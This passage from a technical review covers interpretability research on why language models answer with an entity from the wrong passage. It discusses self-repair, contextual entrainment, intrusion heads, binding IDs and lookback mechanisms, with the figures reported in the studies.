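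Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the removed head added 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

Normalisation should matter less in a comparison between two names, because it scales both logits by nearly the same factor. If "Tomas" leads "Marta" by 2, scaling by 1.02 adds 0.04 to the lead, and such scaling almost never changes which name is ahead. This may help explain why *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation it examined to normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues scored the difference between true and false answers, while Rushing and Nanda scored a single token.

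Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether compensating components switch on after damage or oppose the signal all along. They gave four models with seven to nine billion parameters statements to judge as true or false, and they identified one or two neurons in each model that carried much of the verdict. Instead of simply removing the neurons' signal, they changed it gradually from its normal strength, $\lambda = 1$, through zero to its value for the opposite verdict, $\lambda = -1$. A later component's contribution to the correct verdict approximately followed a straight line:

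$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with $\text{own} = 0.1$ and $\gamma = -0.6$ would lower the score of the correct verdict by 0.5 in the normal model and raise it by 0.1 once the signal is removed. It would appear to compensate for the removal, although its response to the signal never changed. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 52 opposed it in this way and 16 reinforced it. Ahmad and colleagues selected components that write words for truth or falsity, so this ratio may not hold for the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the store sentences, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven opposed the signal.

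### What removing a head can miss

Because of self-repair, removing a head can understate its contribution to a wrong-passage answer. Suppose one head adds 1.5 to Tomas's lead over Marta, but removing it reduces the lead by only 0.6 because suppression of "Tomas" weakens at the same time. Another head adds 0.8, and removing it reduces the lead by the full 0.8. A ranking based only on removal would put the second head first. Comparing each head's direct effect with the effect of removing it would reveal the discrepancy.

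Rushing and Nanda think circuit analysis can often tolerate later components repairing part of the damage from removing a head, because researchers mainly need to know whether the head belongs to the circuit. The most important heads usually still stand out, but heads near the cutoff are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded. They recommend holding the normalisation fixed, using path patching, or avoiding setting outputs to zero, since that changes the length of the final vector most.

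Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided self-repair in the store sentences into its sources. They let $D$ be the direct contribution that the removed heads had made to the right name's lead and $H$ the amount by which the lead actually fell. $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ the effect of normalisation:

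$$H = D - R - B - N$$

In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the ten most important copying heads caused the rest of the model to compensate by 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

Repair was smaller in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters recovered the whole loss, while the one with 12 billion recovered only about 0.12 logits. One reason is that suppressing heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smaller model, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so the smaller model could recover more when suppression weakened. But $B$ also includes any harm that the removal causes in later components, so a lower total does not necessarily mean that fewer components compensate. The general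 pattern also appeared in OPT models. Removal may therefore understate a copying head's role less in large models than in small ones, at least on this task.

None of these studies tested copy suppression or self-repair on prompts with several passages, and the newest models examined by Ahmad, Gupta and their colleagues date from 2024. A second passage could change the result because the suppressing heads would have two designers' names to act on. Gupta and colleagues recount that, in the earlier work on copy suppression, these heads attended about equally to both names in the store sentences once the copying heads' signal was gone. If the same happened in the bridge prompt, removing the heads that copy "Tomas" would weaken the suppression of "Tomas" and strengthen the suppression of "Marta", and both changes would push the model back toward the wrong designer.

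## Experiments with planted sentences that set off copying

Researchers can study copying more simply, without a second passage, by putting a short text before a question that the model can already answer and measuring how the logits change. The text does not contain the answer, so any word from it that becomes more likely is a potential wrong answer.

### Words gain from having appeared

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, did this with GPT-2 XL and four Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They built their prompts from LRE, a collection of facts sorted by relation, such as countries and their capitals. One question was "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", with "orange" as the correct answer. The text in front of it could be one of four kinds:

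- a related sentence, which gives the same kind of fact about something else ("On the inside, bananas are white")
- an irrelevant sentence, which gives a different kind of fact ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa")
- a single random word ("Promotion")
- a counterfactual sentence, which is related but false ("On the inside, bananas are green")

With each of the first three kinds, the logit of the planted word ("white", "Ottawa" or "Promotion") rose in all five models. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment, where a token's logit rises merely because the token appeared earlier in the prompt. The random word is the clearest case, since "Promotion" is unrelated to mangoes.

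Planted words typically started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the added text could multiply it by 10 to 100. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability rose about thirtyfold for irrelevant sentences and tenfold for random words. It rose only about sixfold for related sentences, from 0.5% to 3%, but it started higher because one fruit's color is already a plausible answer for another. On average, the planted word was still an unlikely answer after these increases.

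Counterfactual sentences had a stronger effect than true ones. When the question asked for Greece's continent, "Japan is in Africa" promoted "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" promoted "Asia". The effect therefore depends partly on what the model learned in training. The model has learned nothing that confirms or contradicts a sentence about an invented bridge, so these results don't indicate how strongly such a sentence would promote the name of the bridge's designer.

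Planted sentences can change a model's answers as well as its logits. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) let models answer freely after a planted sentence. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7% after a true sentence about another subject, while the instruction-tuned version's fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%. Liu and Chu scored whether the right answer appeared in the output, so these figures don't show how many wrong answers repeated the planted entity.

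*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports that in two families of models, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, larger models promote the planted word less when the sentence is related to the question. A related sentence raised the planted word's logit by 4.8 in the Pythia model with 410 million parameters and by 3.7 in the one with 12 billion. With irrelevant sentences and random words, larger models instead promoted the planted word more.

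### How a related sentence can help and distract

Related sentences have two seemingly contradictory effects. In the earlier example from Kukreja and colleagues, "The capital of France is Paris" raised the logit of "Berlin" as the capital of Germany. But such a sentence also promotes its own entity, here "Paris", which is a wrong answer.

Niu and colleagues' averages for Llama-3.1-8B show how both can happen:

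| | Without related sentence | With related sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of correct word | 16.72 | 17.47 | +0.75 |
| Logit of planted word | 8.94 | 13.02 | +4.08 |
| Lead of correct word | 7.78 | 4.45 | −3.33 |
| Probability of correct word | 39% | 47% | +8 points |

The correct word became more probable even though its lead over the planted word shrank. A word's probability depends on its logit relative to every other token in the vocabulary, and most of the competition came from words that were not plausible answers. For example, Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". After a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian, its top answers included "Spanish", because the added sentence had made clear that the prompt called for an actual language.

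A related sentence can widen one of Karim and colleagues' two margins, the gap between the candidates and everything else, while narrowing the other, the gap between the right candidate and its rival. Whether the model then answers wrongly depends on how large the second gap was to begin with. The correct capital still led the planted one by 8.1 logits on average, but for constellations the lead fell from 5.7 to 0.9, so the planted name could easily score higher than the correct one in individual prompts.

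In Llama-3.1-8B, related sentences also raised the planted word's logit more reliably than the correct word's. They raised the planted word's logit in all 16 relations that Niu and colleagues list, but lowered the correct word's logit in six.

### Finding entrainment heads with a learned mask

Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Testing heads one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination, so they searched for a set at once. They gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B a switch that could set its output to zero, and trained the switches while leaving the model unchanged.

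Gradient descent, the usual training method, needs quantities that it can adjust in small steps, and a switch is either on or off. Each switch therefore had an adjustable score $s_i$. In each training step, the method added random noise to the score and switched the head off if the result passed a threshold. It then adjusted the score as if the switch had been a smooth dial. Writing $\ell$ for a logit and $\sigma(s_i)$ for the score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, the search minimized

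$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(\text{planted}) - \ell(\text{correct}) + \frac{\lambda}{1024}\sum_{i=1}^{1024}\sigma(s_i)$$

The first two terms reward a larger lead for the correct word. The last one, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes switching off many heads.

The search ran separately for each of 15 relations and found between 30 heads (2.9%) for the languages of countries and 110 (10.7%) for products and their makers. Niu and colleagues call these entrainment heads. Switching off the 36 heads found for capitals lowered the planted city's average logit from 12.99 to 8.01 on prompts held back from the search. Its average rank among all tokens dropped from about 38th to 1,290th, compared with 1,757th when the prompt contained no planted sentence.

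In one example, the prompt stated that "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. The model's top prediction was the first part of "Abuja", with "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth. With the 36 heads turned off, "Berlin" fell to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th. "Berlin" did not appear in the prompt, so copying alone cannot explain its high rank. The sentence about Germany apparently also promoted words that the model associates with Germany.

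However, these results show a change in logits rather than fewer errors, because the correct capital ranked first in all the held-out prompts even before the researchers switched off any heads. The capitals relation also includes only 24 countries. Switching off the heads did more than undo the effect of the planted sentence. The correct city's logit lead was 10.76 without the sentence, 7.69 with it, and 13.20 with the sentence present and the heads off. The search rewarded any increase in the lead, so it may have picked some heads that support wrong capitals for reasons unrelated to the planted sentence.

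Switching off the 36 heads had small side effects on most tests. Accuracy at correcting spelling and translating words from a few examples fell by up to about three percentage points. The average on ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 56.3% to 55.5%, although virology fell five points. On other relations, the results depended on the scoring. The accuracy of the model's first choice fell from 72% to 54.5% for the country of a landmark, but rose from 37% to 60.3% for a country's language. Niu and colleagues consider first-choice accuracy unreliable because some questions have several good answers, such as red or green for the color of apples. They prefer to count an answer as correct if it is among the top three or ten. But most landmarks are in only one country, so their explanation fits the landmark result less well.

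The set of heads also changed from run to run. Five more searches on capitals found between 60 and 96 heads each. Overlap, measured as the number of heads found by both runs divided by the number found by either, was between 0.32 and 0.55 for any two runs, compared with about 0.03 to 0.05 for random sets of these sizes. Many heads turned up repeatedly, but the search did not identify one definite circuit. Niu and colleagues suggest that backup heads may be one reason.

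They conclude that the heads are specific to a relation, although the heads for capitals also weakened entrainment in every other relation they tested. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) later found a shared core alongside relation-specific parts.

### Copying with and without a matching cue

An induction head makes a token more likely because the text before it matches the current text. Contextual entrainment doesn't require such a match. When the prompt begins with "Promotion", there is no earlier word to cue it, yet the model still makes it more likely. The related sentences distinguish the two mechanisms less clearly. In the mango prompt, "are" comes right before "white" and is also the last word of the question, so an induction head could make "white" more likely too.

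Kukreja and colleagues call copying that needs no matching cue "parroting", and they measured how much copying remained when they removed the cue. They took prompts with the pattern A B … A, where induction predicts B, and replaced the first A with another token, C, to get C B … A. This kept B in the same position but left nothing before it that matched the final A.

The test covered ten copying heads in each of five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. Without the cue, these heads typically kept 7% to 26% of their direct contribution to B's logit, depending on the model. A comparison group of induction heads kept at most 4%. So the copying heads also relied mostly on the cue, but part of their copying continued without it. Induction and parroting can therefore occur in the same head, so sorting heads into one group or the other would be misleading.

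Kukreja and colleagues also checked that these heads copy the words they attend to. They replaced the information a head read at one position with that of a different word, while keeping its attention weights fixed. The head's output shifted toward the new word. With several planted words, some heads wrote a mixture of them, roughly in proportion to the attention each word received, but this mixture accounted for only a small part of their output.

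In the bridge prompt, both kinds of copying could promote the wrong designer. The repeated "was designed by" is the cue for induction. Parroting could promote "Tomas" even if the rival passage used different words, such as "Tomas Reyes drew up the plans for the Birch Bridge".

### How an irrelevant sentence weakens the right answer

A planted word can win because its own logit rises or because the correct answer's logit falls. Niu and colleagues concentrated on the first. Kukreja and colleagues wanted to explain the second, in particular why a sentence that proposes no rival answer should reduce support for the correct one. They illustrate the problem with "The capital of Germany is":

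| Text before the question | Kind of text | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Contains the answer | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Related | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | Random | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | Irrelevant, short | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Irrelevant, longer | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Counterfactual | −2.6 |

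Unlike Niu and colleagues' sentence, the counterfactual sentence makes a false claim about the country in the question. It is also the only text in the table that states a wrong answer to the question.

These figures come from a single question. Across the factual questions, short irrelevant sentences lowered the correct answer's logit in four of the five models, by 0.4 to 1.5 on average, and raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B the logit fell by 1.45, but the correct answer's lead over its strongest competitor fell by only 0.28. The competitor's logit therefore fell by most of the same amount, and the drop did little to change which answer came first.

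Kukreja and colleagues traced the information through the network to find the cause. The MLPs still added facts associated with Germany at the word "Germany", so the irrelevant sentence had not erased them. The MLPs also added words associated with computers at "Computers", and copying heads moved some of this content to the answer position.

Next, the researchers examined ten heads in the middle layers of each model that attend to the answer when the prompt contains it. These heads put 19% to 27% of their attention on a correct answer in a matching phrase, such as "Berlin" in a sentence about Germany's capital, and only about 1% on unrelated text. This difference is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose heads that put little attention on unrelated text. But the heads also attended strongly to a wrong answer of the right type, even when it was outside the matching phrase.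 For the Germany question, they could attend to a city such as "Madrid" even if the sentence containing it wasn't about capitals.

This finding bears most directly on wrong-passage answers. If similar heads respond to any designer's name, they could attend to "Tomas" even though his sentence is about another bridge. But this test measured only attention, and Kukreja and colleagues did not check whether the heads attend more to the right candidate when two are present.

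One experiment replaced the output of all middle-layer heads at the answer position with their output from a run without the added sentence. In four models, this reversed 41% to 90% of the drop in the correct answer's logit. In Qwen2.5-7B, it did not help with long irrelevant paragraphs. The replacement also removed 33% to 87% of the benefit of a sentence that contained the answer, so it was too broad to serve as a remedy.

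### Intrusion heads

Kukreja and colleagues then searched for individual heads that read the irrelevant text and contribute less to the right answer when it is present. They gave each head $h$ an intrusion score, averaged over $N$ prompts:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \cdot \max\big(0,\; c_i^{\text{without}} - c_i^{\text{with}}\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of attention that the head puts on the irrelevant text from the answer position, and $c_i$ is its direct contribution to the correct answer's logit, measured without and with that text. Suppose a head puts 0.4 of its attention on the sentence about computers, and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Its score for that prompt is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. A head scores zero if it puts no attention on the sentence, or if its contribution to "Berlin" stays the same or grows.

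The heads with the highest scores, called intrusion heads, are mostly in the last third of the network. Adding irrelevant text made them promote its words more and the correct answer less. Much of the added support for the planted words came from what the heads read in the irrelevant text, but the loss of support for the correct answer came almost entirely from the rest of the prompt. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the largest part of that loss came from what the heads read at the answer position itself. So "Berlin" loses support because the heads pass on less of what the question would otherwise provide, not because "Computers" directly pushes it down.

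Intrusion heads differ from entrainment heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 intrusion heads was among Niu and colleagues' 36 entrainment heads for capitals. Two random sets of these sizes would share 0.7 heads on average, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence by itself. The two sets differ more clearly in position, with 17 of the 20 intrusion heads in the last third of the network, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

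### Blocking ten heads

To reduce the damage, Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context. They call this a knockout, but the heads stayed in place and could still read the question. If a head gives a share $a$ of its attention to the context, and its reading of everything else contributes $U$, its output after blocking is

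$$\text{output} = \frac{U}{1-a}$$

because the attention weights must still add up to one. With $a = 0.4$, whatever the head reads elsewhere counts 1.67 times as much. Blocking therefore removes the planted words and also strengthens the head's reading of the question.

The researchers chose the heads once, using simple factual questions. They left out heads that also scored highly as retrieval heads, which attend to the token in the prompt that the model is copying as it writes an answer. They then tested four models on two sets of math problems with irrelevant details, and on two question-answering tasks, HotpotQA and PubMedQA, with extra passages. They measured recovery as the share of lost accuracy that the intervention restored:

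| Task | Blocking about 10 heads | Oracle replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (math) | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC (math) | 58.5% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 97.6% |

The oracle replacement swaps the whole residual stream at the answer position for the one from a run without the distracting text, and repeats this for every token the model writes. It is not a practical remedy, since someone has to know which text to remove and run the model without it. It also acts very late, at layer 30 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. By then the state may already contain most of the answer, so a recovery near 100% says little about where the damage began. (Recovery above 100% means that the model did better than it had without the distraction.)

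Each HotpotQA question came with two passages needed for the answer and up to eight others. With eight extra passages, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 68% to 18%. Blocking the ten heads raised it to 47%, and the oracle replacement raised it to 62%. But with four extra passages, blocking left Llama's accuracy at 44% and lowered Qwen's from 50% to 46%.

The average recovery of 57% is uncertain because a second summary of the same study gives 45.3% for PubMedQA instead of 63.3%, which would lower the average to about 52%. Blocking all of the top 20 heads, including those that also help with retrieval, recovered only 30.5%, which was worse than blocking fewer heads.

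It is also unclear why blocking works so well. On the simple factual questions, blocking the ten heads raised the correct answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by only about 0.01, although irrelevant text had lowered it by 1.5 to 1.9. The gains on longer tasks may come from lower logits for competing words or from small effects that add up over many generated tokens. Kukreja and colleagues did not distinguish between these possibilities.

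### What changes when both names are in the prompt

Most of these experiments use questions that the model can answer from its weights, and only the wrong word appears in the prompt. Contextual entrainment therefore clearly favors the wrong word, since it raises the probability of words that have already appeared.

Both designers appear in the bridge prompt. If appearing there added four logits to "Marta" and four to "Tomas", the difference between their logits would stay the same. Entrainment could then explain why the model names Tomas instead of making up a name such as "Ingrid", but not why it names him rather than Marta. To explain that, entrainment would have to raise the logit for "Tomas" more than the logit for "Marta", perhaps because of his position in the prompt or the wording of his passage. Neither Niu and colleagues nor Kukreja and colleagues measured such a difference between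 two passages.

Switching off entrainment heads could also stop the model from copying "Marta" as the designer of the Alder Bridge. The search for these heads rewarded a model for preferring a remembered answer to one in the prompt, but the model has no memory of who designed this bridge and can only get the name from the prompt. Niu and colleagues' tests for side effects did not include questions that required a name found only in the prompt.

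Some of Kukreja and colleagues' prompts come closer to the bridge problem. The store sentences about Mary and John contain both names, but the irrelevant text before them adds no other candidates. HotpotQA provides several passages, some of which may contain rival entities. The accuracy scores don't show how often the model took its wrong answer from one of those passages, and a model may have learned some of the answers in training.

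Another problem with blocking attention to the context is that the bridge prompt's context includes the target passage. Kukreja and colleagues tested a similar case by combining a sentence that contained the answer with an irrelevant one. When they blocked a set of 20 intrusion heads from attending to either sentence, the correct answer became less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. To avoid blocking the useful sentence, they had to mark in advance which part of the prompt was irrelevant.

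## Activation-swapping experiments on how an entity is tied to its attribute

A model can copy either designer's name into its answer. Which name is right depends on the link between each designer and their bridge, which researchers call binding. Models can't keep the pairs apart only by matching words, because they also answer correctly when the question and the passage are worded differently. Researchers have looked for the link inside models by swapping internal states between prompts or between names, often aiming to make the model give the wrong name.

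### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask where one of them lives. Their main model was the open model LLaMA-30b. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same binding ID, an abstract tag that doesn't depend on the words. In the bridge prompt, "Alder" and "Marta" would share tag 0, and "Birch" and "Tomas" would share tag 1. To answer a question about Alder, the model would look for the name with Alder's tag.

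In their account, the model stores a tag by adding a vector to the state at each word. For an entity $e$ and an attribute $a$ with tag $k$,

$$\text{state}(e) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \text{state}(a) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The first term represents the word, and the second represents the tag. The number $k$ is the same for both members of a pair, but the vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ can differ.

Feng and Steinhardt first replaced the activations at Alice's country with those at a country in the same position in another prompt, keeping the rest of the context fixed. The model then gave the new country's capital for Alice and still answered correctly for Bob. Next, they made the model treat the two people's activations as if they had swapped positions in the text, which hardly changed the answers. The model therefore wasn't simply pairing each person with the nearest country.

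To change the tags without changing the words, they averaged the states at the first and second countries over 500 samples. Averaging removes most of what is specific to a word, so the difference between the two averages approximates the difference between the tags:

$$\Delta_A = \mathbb{E}[\text{state at second attribute}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{state at first attribute}] \approx b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

They then added $\Delta_A$ to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's. In the bridge prompt, this would give Marta the tag of the Birch Bridge and Tomas the tag of the Alder Bridge. They did the same for the people, using a separate difference vector. The table gives the share of correct answers:

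| Where they exchanged the tags | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and people | 97% | 99% |
| Countries, using random vectors of the same length | 98% | 100% |

Swapping the tags on one side made the model prefer the other person's city in 97% to 100% of cases. Swapping them on both sides restored the right answer, so the edits had changed which person was paired with which city and not just damaged the model's states.

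These errors differ slightly from wrong-passage answers because the prompt names countries and the model answers with their capitals. But Feng and Steinhardt also used sentences such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", where the answer appears in the prompt, and the success rate was again 97% to 100%. They scored only the candidate answers in each prompt, so the figures don't measure how often the model would write the wrong name when answering freely.

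The vectors also worked across tasks. In prompts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tag differences with vectors from another task. Accuracy was 80% with vectors from sentences about favourite foods, 88% with the task's own vectors, and about 30% with random ones. Vectors from prompts that listed all the people before all the countries gave 87%, so the tags don't depend on the two members of a pair sharing a clause.

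But on a multiple-choice task, an instruction-tuned model with 13 billion parameters appeared to store each option's letter directly in the state at the option's text, instead of using a separate tag to link the two.

Accuracy also depends on the distance between tags. It fell to about 50% when Feng and Steinhardt gave the two pairs nearly identical tags, and recovered when they moved the tags apart. A model might therefore confuse two bridges if their tags were very similar, but this experiment doesn't show whether that happens in unedited prompts.

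### An order direction

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for what distinguishes one tag from another. Their prompts listed seven objects, each in its own lettered box, as in "The coffee is in Box Z", and asked what one of the boxes contained. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the states at the box labels. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction tracked each box's position in the list, regardless of its label. Dai and colleagues call this information an ordering ID.

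To test whether the model uses this direction, they moved the first box's state along it in steps. With $B$ for the projection onto the directions they had found, $v$ for the size of a step and $\beta$ for the number of steps, the new state was

$$x^{*} = x + \alpha B^{\top}(Bx + \beta v)$$

In one prompt, Box Z contained the coffee, and the other boxes contained a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, in that order. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps gave "map" again instead of "coat", but four, five and six steps gave "string", "watch" and "meat". On average, each object's logit rose most when the number of steps roughly matched its place in the list. In the bridge prompt, one step at "Alder" should make the model answer "Tomas".

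Each object seems to correspond to a range along the direction, which would explain why some steps repeat or skip an answer. This pattern also suggests that a small disturbance would move the model to a neighbouring pair. But Dai and colleagues made large edits, and with $\alpha = 3$ their formula also enlarges whatever the state already contains in these directions, so the edited states may differ from any that occur naturally.

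Researchers found similar order directions in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) also describes a subspace that carries binding information. Steering this subspace still changed models' outputs after the surrounding text changed.

### The lookback

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues traced how the answer position in Llama-3-70B-Instruct obtains the right name, which a tag on each word doesn't explain. They used short stories about what characters believe. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds.

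They call the mechanism a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to some content that the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position that will need the content. When an attention head's query matches the pointer to the address, the head brings back the content, which they call the payload. Applied to the bridge prompt, their account has five steps:

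1. The model gives "Alder" and "Birch" ordering IDs for first and second bridge, and "Marta" and "Tomas" ordering IDs for first and second designer.
2. It copies the ID for first bridge from "Alder" to the state at "Marta", where it serves as an address.
3. When the question mentions "Alder" again, the model retrieves the ID for first bridge and copies it to "by", the answer position, as a pointer.
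4. Attention heads at "by" match this pointer to the address at "Marta" and bring back the ID for first designer. This is the binding lookback.
5. The ID for first designer then acts as a second pointer. Heads in later layers match it to the same ID at "Marta" and bring back the name itself. This is the answer lookback.

Induction heads and lookbacks both match information at two positions. An induction head matches the current text to a copy of the preceding text, while a lookback matches two copies of an abstract tag, so the passage and the question can use different words.

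The clearest evidence comes from swaps at the last token of the prompt. Prakash and colleagues used two stories. The right answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink. The other story reversed the order of the characters and their containers and introduced new drinks, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the state at the last token from the other story into the original, one layer at a time. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the copied state already contained the name of the drink. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, which was wrong for both prompts.

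For the bridge prompt, the corresponding swap would copy a state from another prompt that also asks about the Alder Bridge. If the Alder passage came second in that other prompt, the copied state would contain the ID for the second designer, and the model would answer the original prompt with "Tomas". If the state instead contained a request for the designer of the Alder Bridge, the model would answer "Marta". This gives a more specific description of the middle stage in Variengien and Winsor's experiments.

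Prakash and colleagues located the earlier steps with two more swaps. In the first, they reversed the two sentences of a story and copied each drink's state from the reversed version into the original. This changed the drinks' tags but not the words, and the model answered with the other drink. The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38. In the second, they copied the states at the characters and containers, which had the same effect in layers 20 to 34, but only when they held the states at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer changed together and still matched, as they did when Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the tags on both sides.

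The same series of swaps gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In partial tests on BigToM, a set of more varied stories about beliefs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct also stored pointers and payloads in similar layers, but in different subspaces. A tag vector from one kind of text might therefore not work in another.

Word order within a passage could also matter. The address at "Marta" can include Alder's tag only because "Alder" comes earlier. If the passage said "Marta Klein designed the Alder Bridge", the state at "Marta" could not yet contain information about Alder. The model could still pair the first designer with the first bridge by order alone, or store the link at "Alder" instead. Models evidently have some way to make the link in this order, since the objects come before their boxes in Dai and colleagues' prompts.

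The state at a name can also contain information about more than one entity. Probes can recover both the entity that the text is currently describing and the one just before it from two largely separate parts of a single token's state, so the state at "Tomas" could include information about the previous passage. But models appear to use only the part about the current entity to answer direct factual questions, even when a probe can read the answer from the other part. Open models also do little better than chance on sentences that require two bindings at one token, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", though some recent frontier models can interpret them correctly.

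### The heads that follow the tags

Swapping whole states shows where information is, but not which attention heads move it. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues traced an entity-tracking circuit in which a small set of heads used an entity's position to retrieve its attribute. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used the roles of the heads in that circuit as a guide for a harder task, in which the entity-attribute pairs change partway through the prompt.

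In Oh and Demberg's example, the rabbit starts in Box R, the sock in Box S and the toy in Box T. An instruction then exchanges the contents of R and S, and the model is asked what Box R now contains (the sock). The model could update all its pairs as soon as it processes the instruction, or keep the original pairs and apply the exchange only when it answers. The results favour the second option. Swapping activations at the answer position changed the answer more than swapping them at the end of the instruction, and the model retrieved "sock" directly from its first mention.

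Researchers used path patching to find the attention heads involved in choosing the right object in two Gemma and two Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In Gemma2-9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 heads chose the right object in 89% of prompts, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Chance is 33% because the score counts only the three objects in the prompt. The circuits in the other models kept 3% to 11% of the heads and reached 71% to 91% accuracy.

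One group of heads in this circuit selects which pair to read from. Oh and Demberg replaced these heads' attention weights in the original prompt with those from a prompt in which Box R was the second box instead of the first. This raised the logit of "rabbit", the wrong object, by 6.79 in Gemma2-9B. The swap changed only where the heads read, so shifting the attention of a few heads can strongly promote a rival entity.

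They then tested whether these heads find a pair by matching tags. They estimated the average query and key for each tag and shifted one or both from the original tag to another. The table shows how often the heads' main focus moved to the other pair, and how much the wrong object's logit gained on the right one's:

| What they shifted | Gemma2-9B: focus moved | Gemma2-9B: logit gain | Llama3.1-8B: focus moved | Llama3.1-8B: logit gain |
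|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 6% | 0.48 | 12% | 1.02 |
| Query | 47% | 4.25 | 6% | 0.83 |
| Keys at boxes and objects | 31% | 3.51 | 36% | 2.92 |
| Keys at boxes only | 42% | 0.04 | 40% | −0.02 |
| Keys at objects only | 35% | 4.35 | 26% | 2.70 |
| Query and keys together | 12% | 1.57 | 27% | 1.05 |

In Gemma2-9B, shifting either the query or the keys redirected the heads, and shifting both mostly cancelled the effect, as expected if the heads compare tags. In Llama3.1-8B, shifting the query had no more effect than shifting it in a random direction. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama models carry the binding mainly in their keys, but note that average differences could miss information that a model stores in a more complicated way. Gemma3-12B behaved like Gemma2-9B, but the effects were much smaller, and shifting the query produced a logit gain of only 0.41.

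Shifting the keys at the boxes moved the heads' attention but left the logits almost unchanged in both models. More attention to the rival passage therefore doesn't always raise the rival entity's logit. The effect depends on whether the heads attend to the rival's name or to another word in its passage.

### How models come to use binding IDs

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied how training data affects this mechanism by training small models from scratch. Each five-token training sequence lists two entities, each followed by its attribute, and then repeats one of the entities. For "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall". At the last token, they subtracted the average vector for questions about one pair and added the average for the other. The flip rate is how often the model then gave the other entity's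 attribute.

The flip rate was 100% when any token could serve as an entity or an attribute during training, but 44% when every token always had the same role. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with larger vocabularies. With less varied data, a model can apparently rely more on the tokens themselves and less on an abstract tag. In ordinary text, "Marta" is nearly always a person, which resembles the condition with fixed roles. But ordinary text is far more varied in other ways, and pretrained models develop binding IDs.

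An MLP without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, so Li and Webb conclude that binding IDs don't depend on the transformer's design. However, the first pair always occupied the same two positions in their sequences. A network could have learned to read from the second or the fourth token, and exchanging the average vectors would then flip its answer just as reliably. The position test that Feng and Steinhardt used on LLaMA-30b could help show whether the network relies on a fixed position or an abstract tag.

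### Induced errors and natural ones

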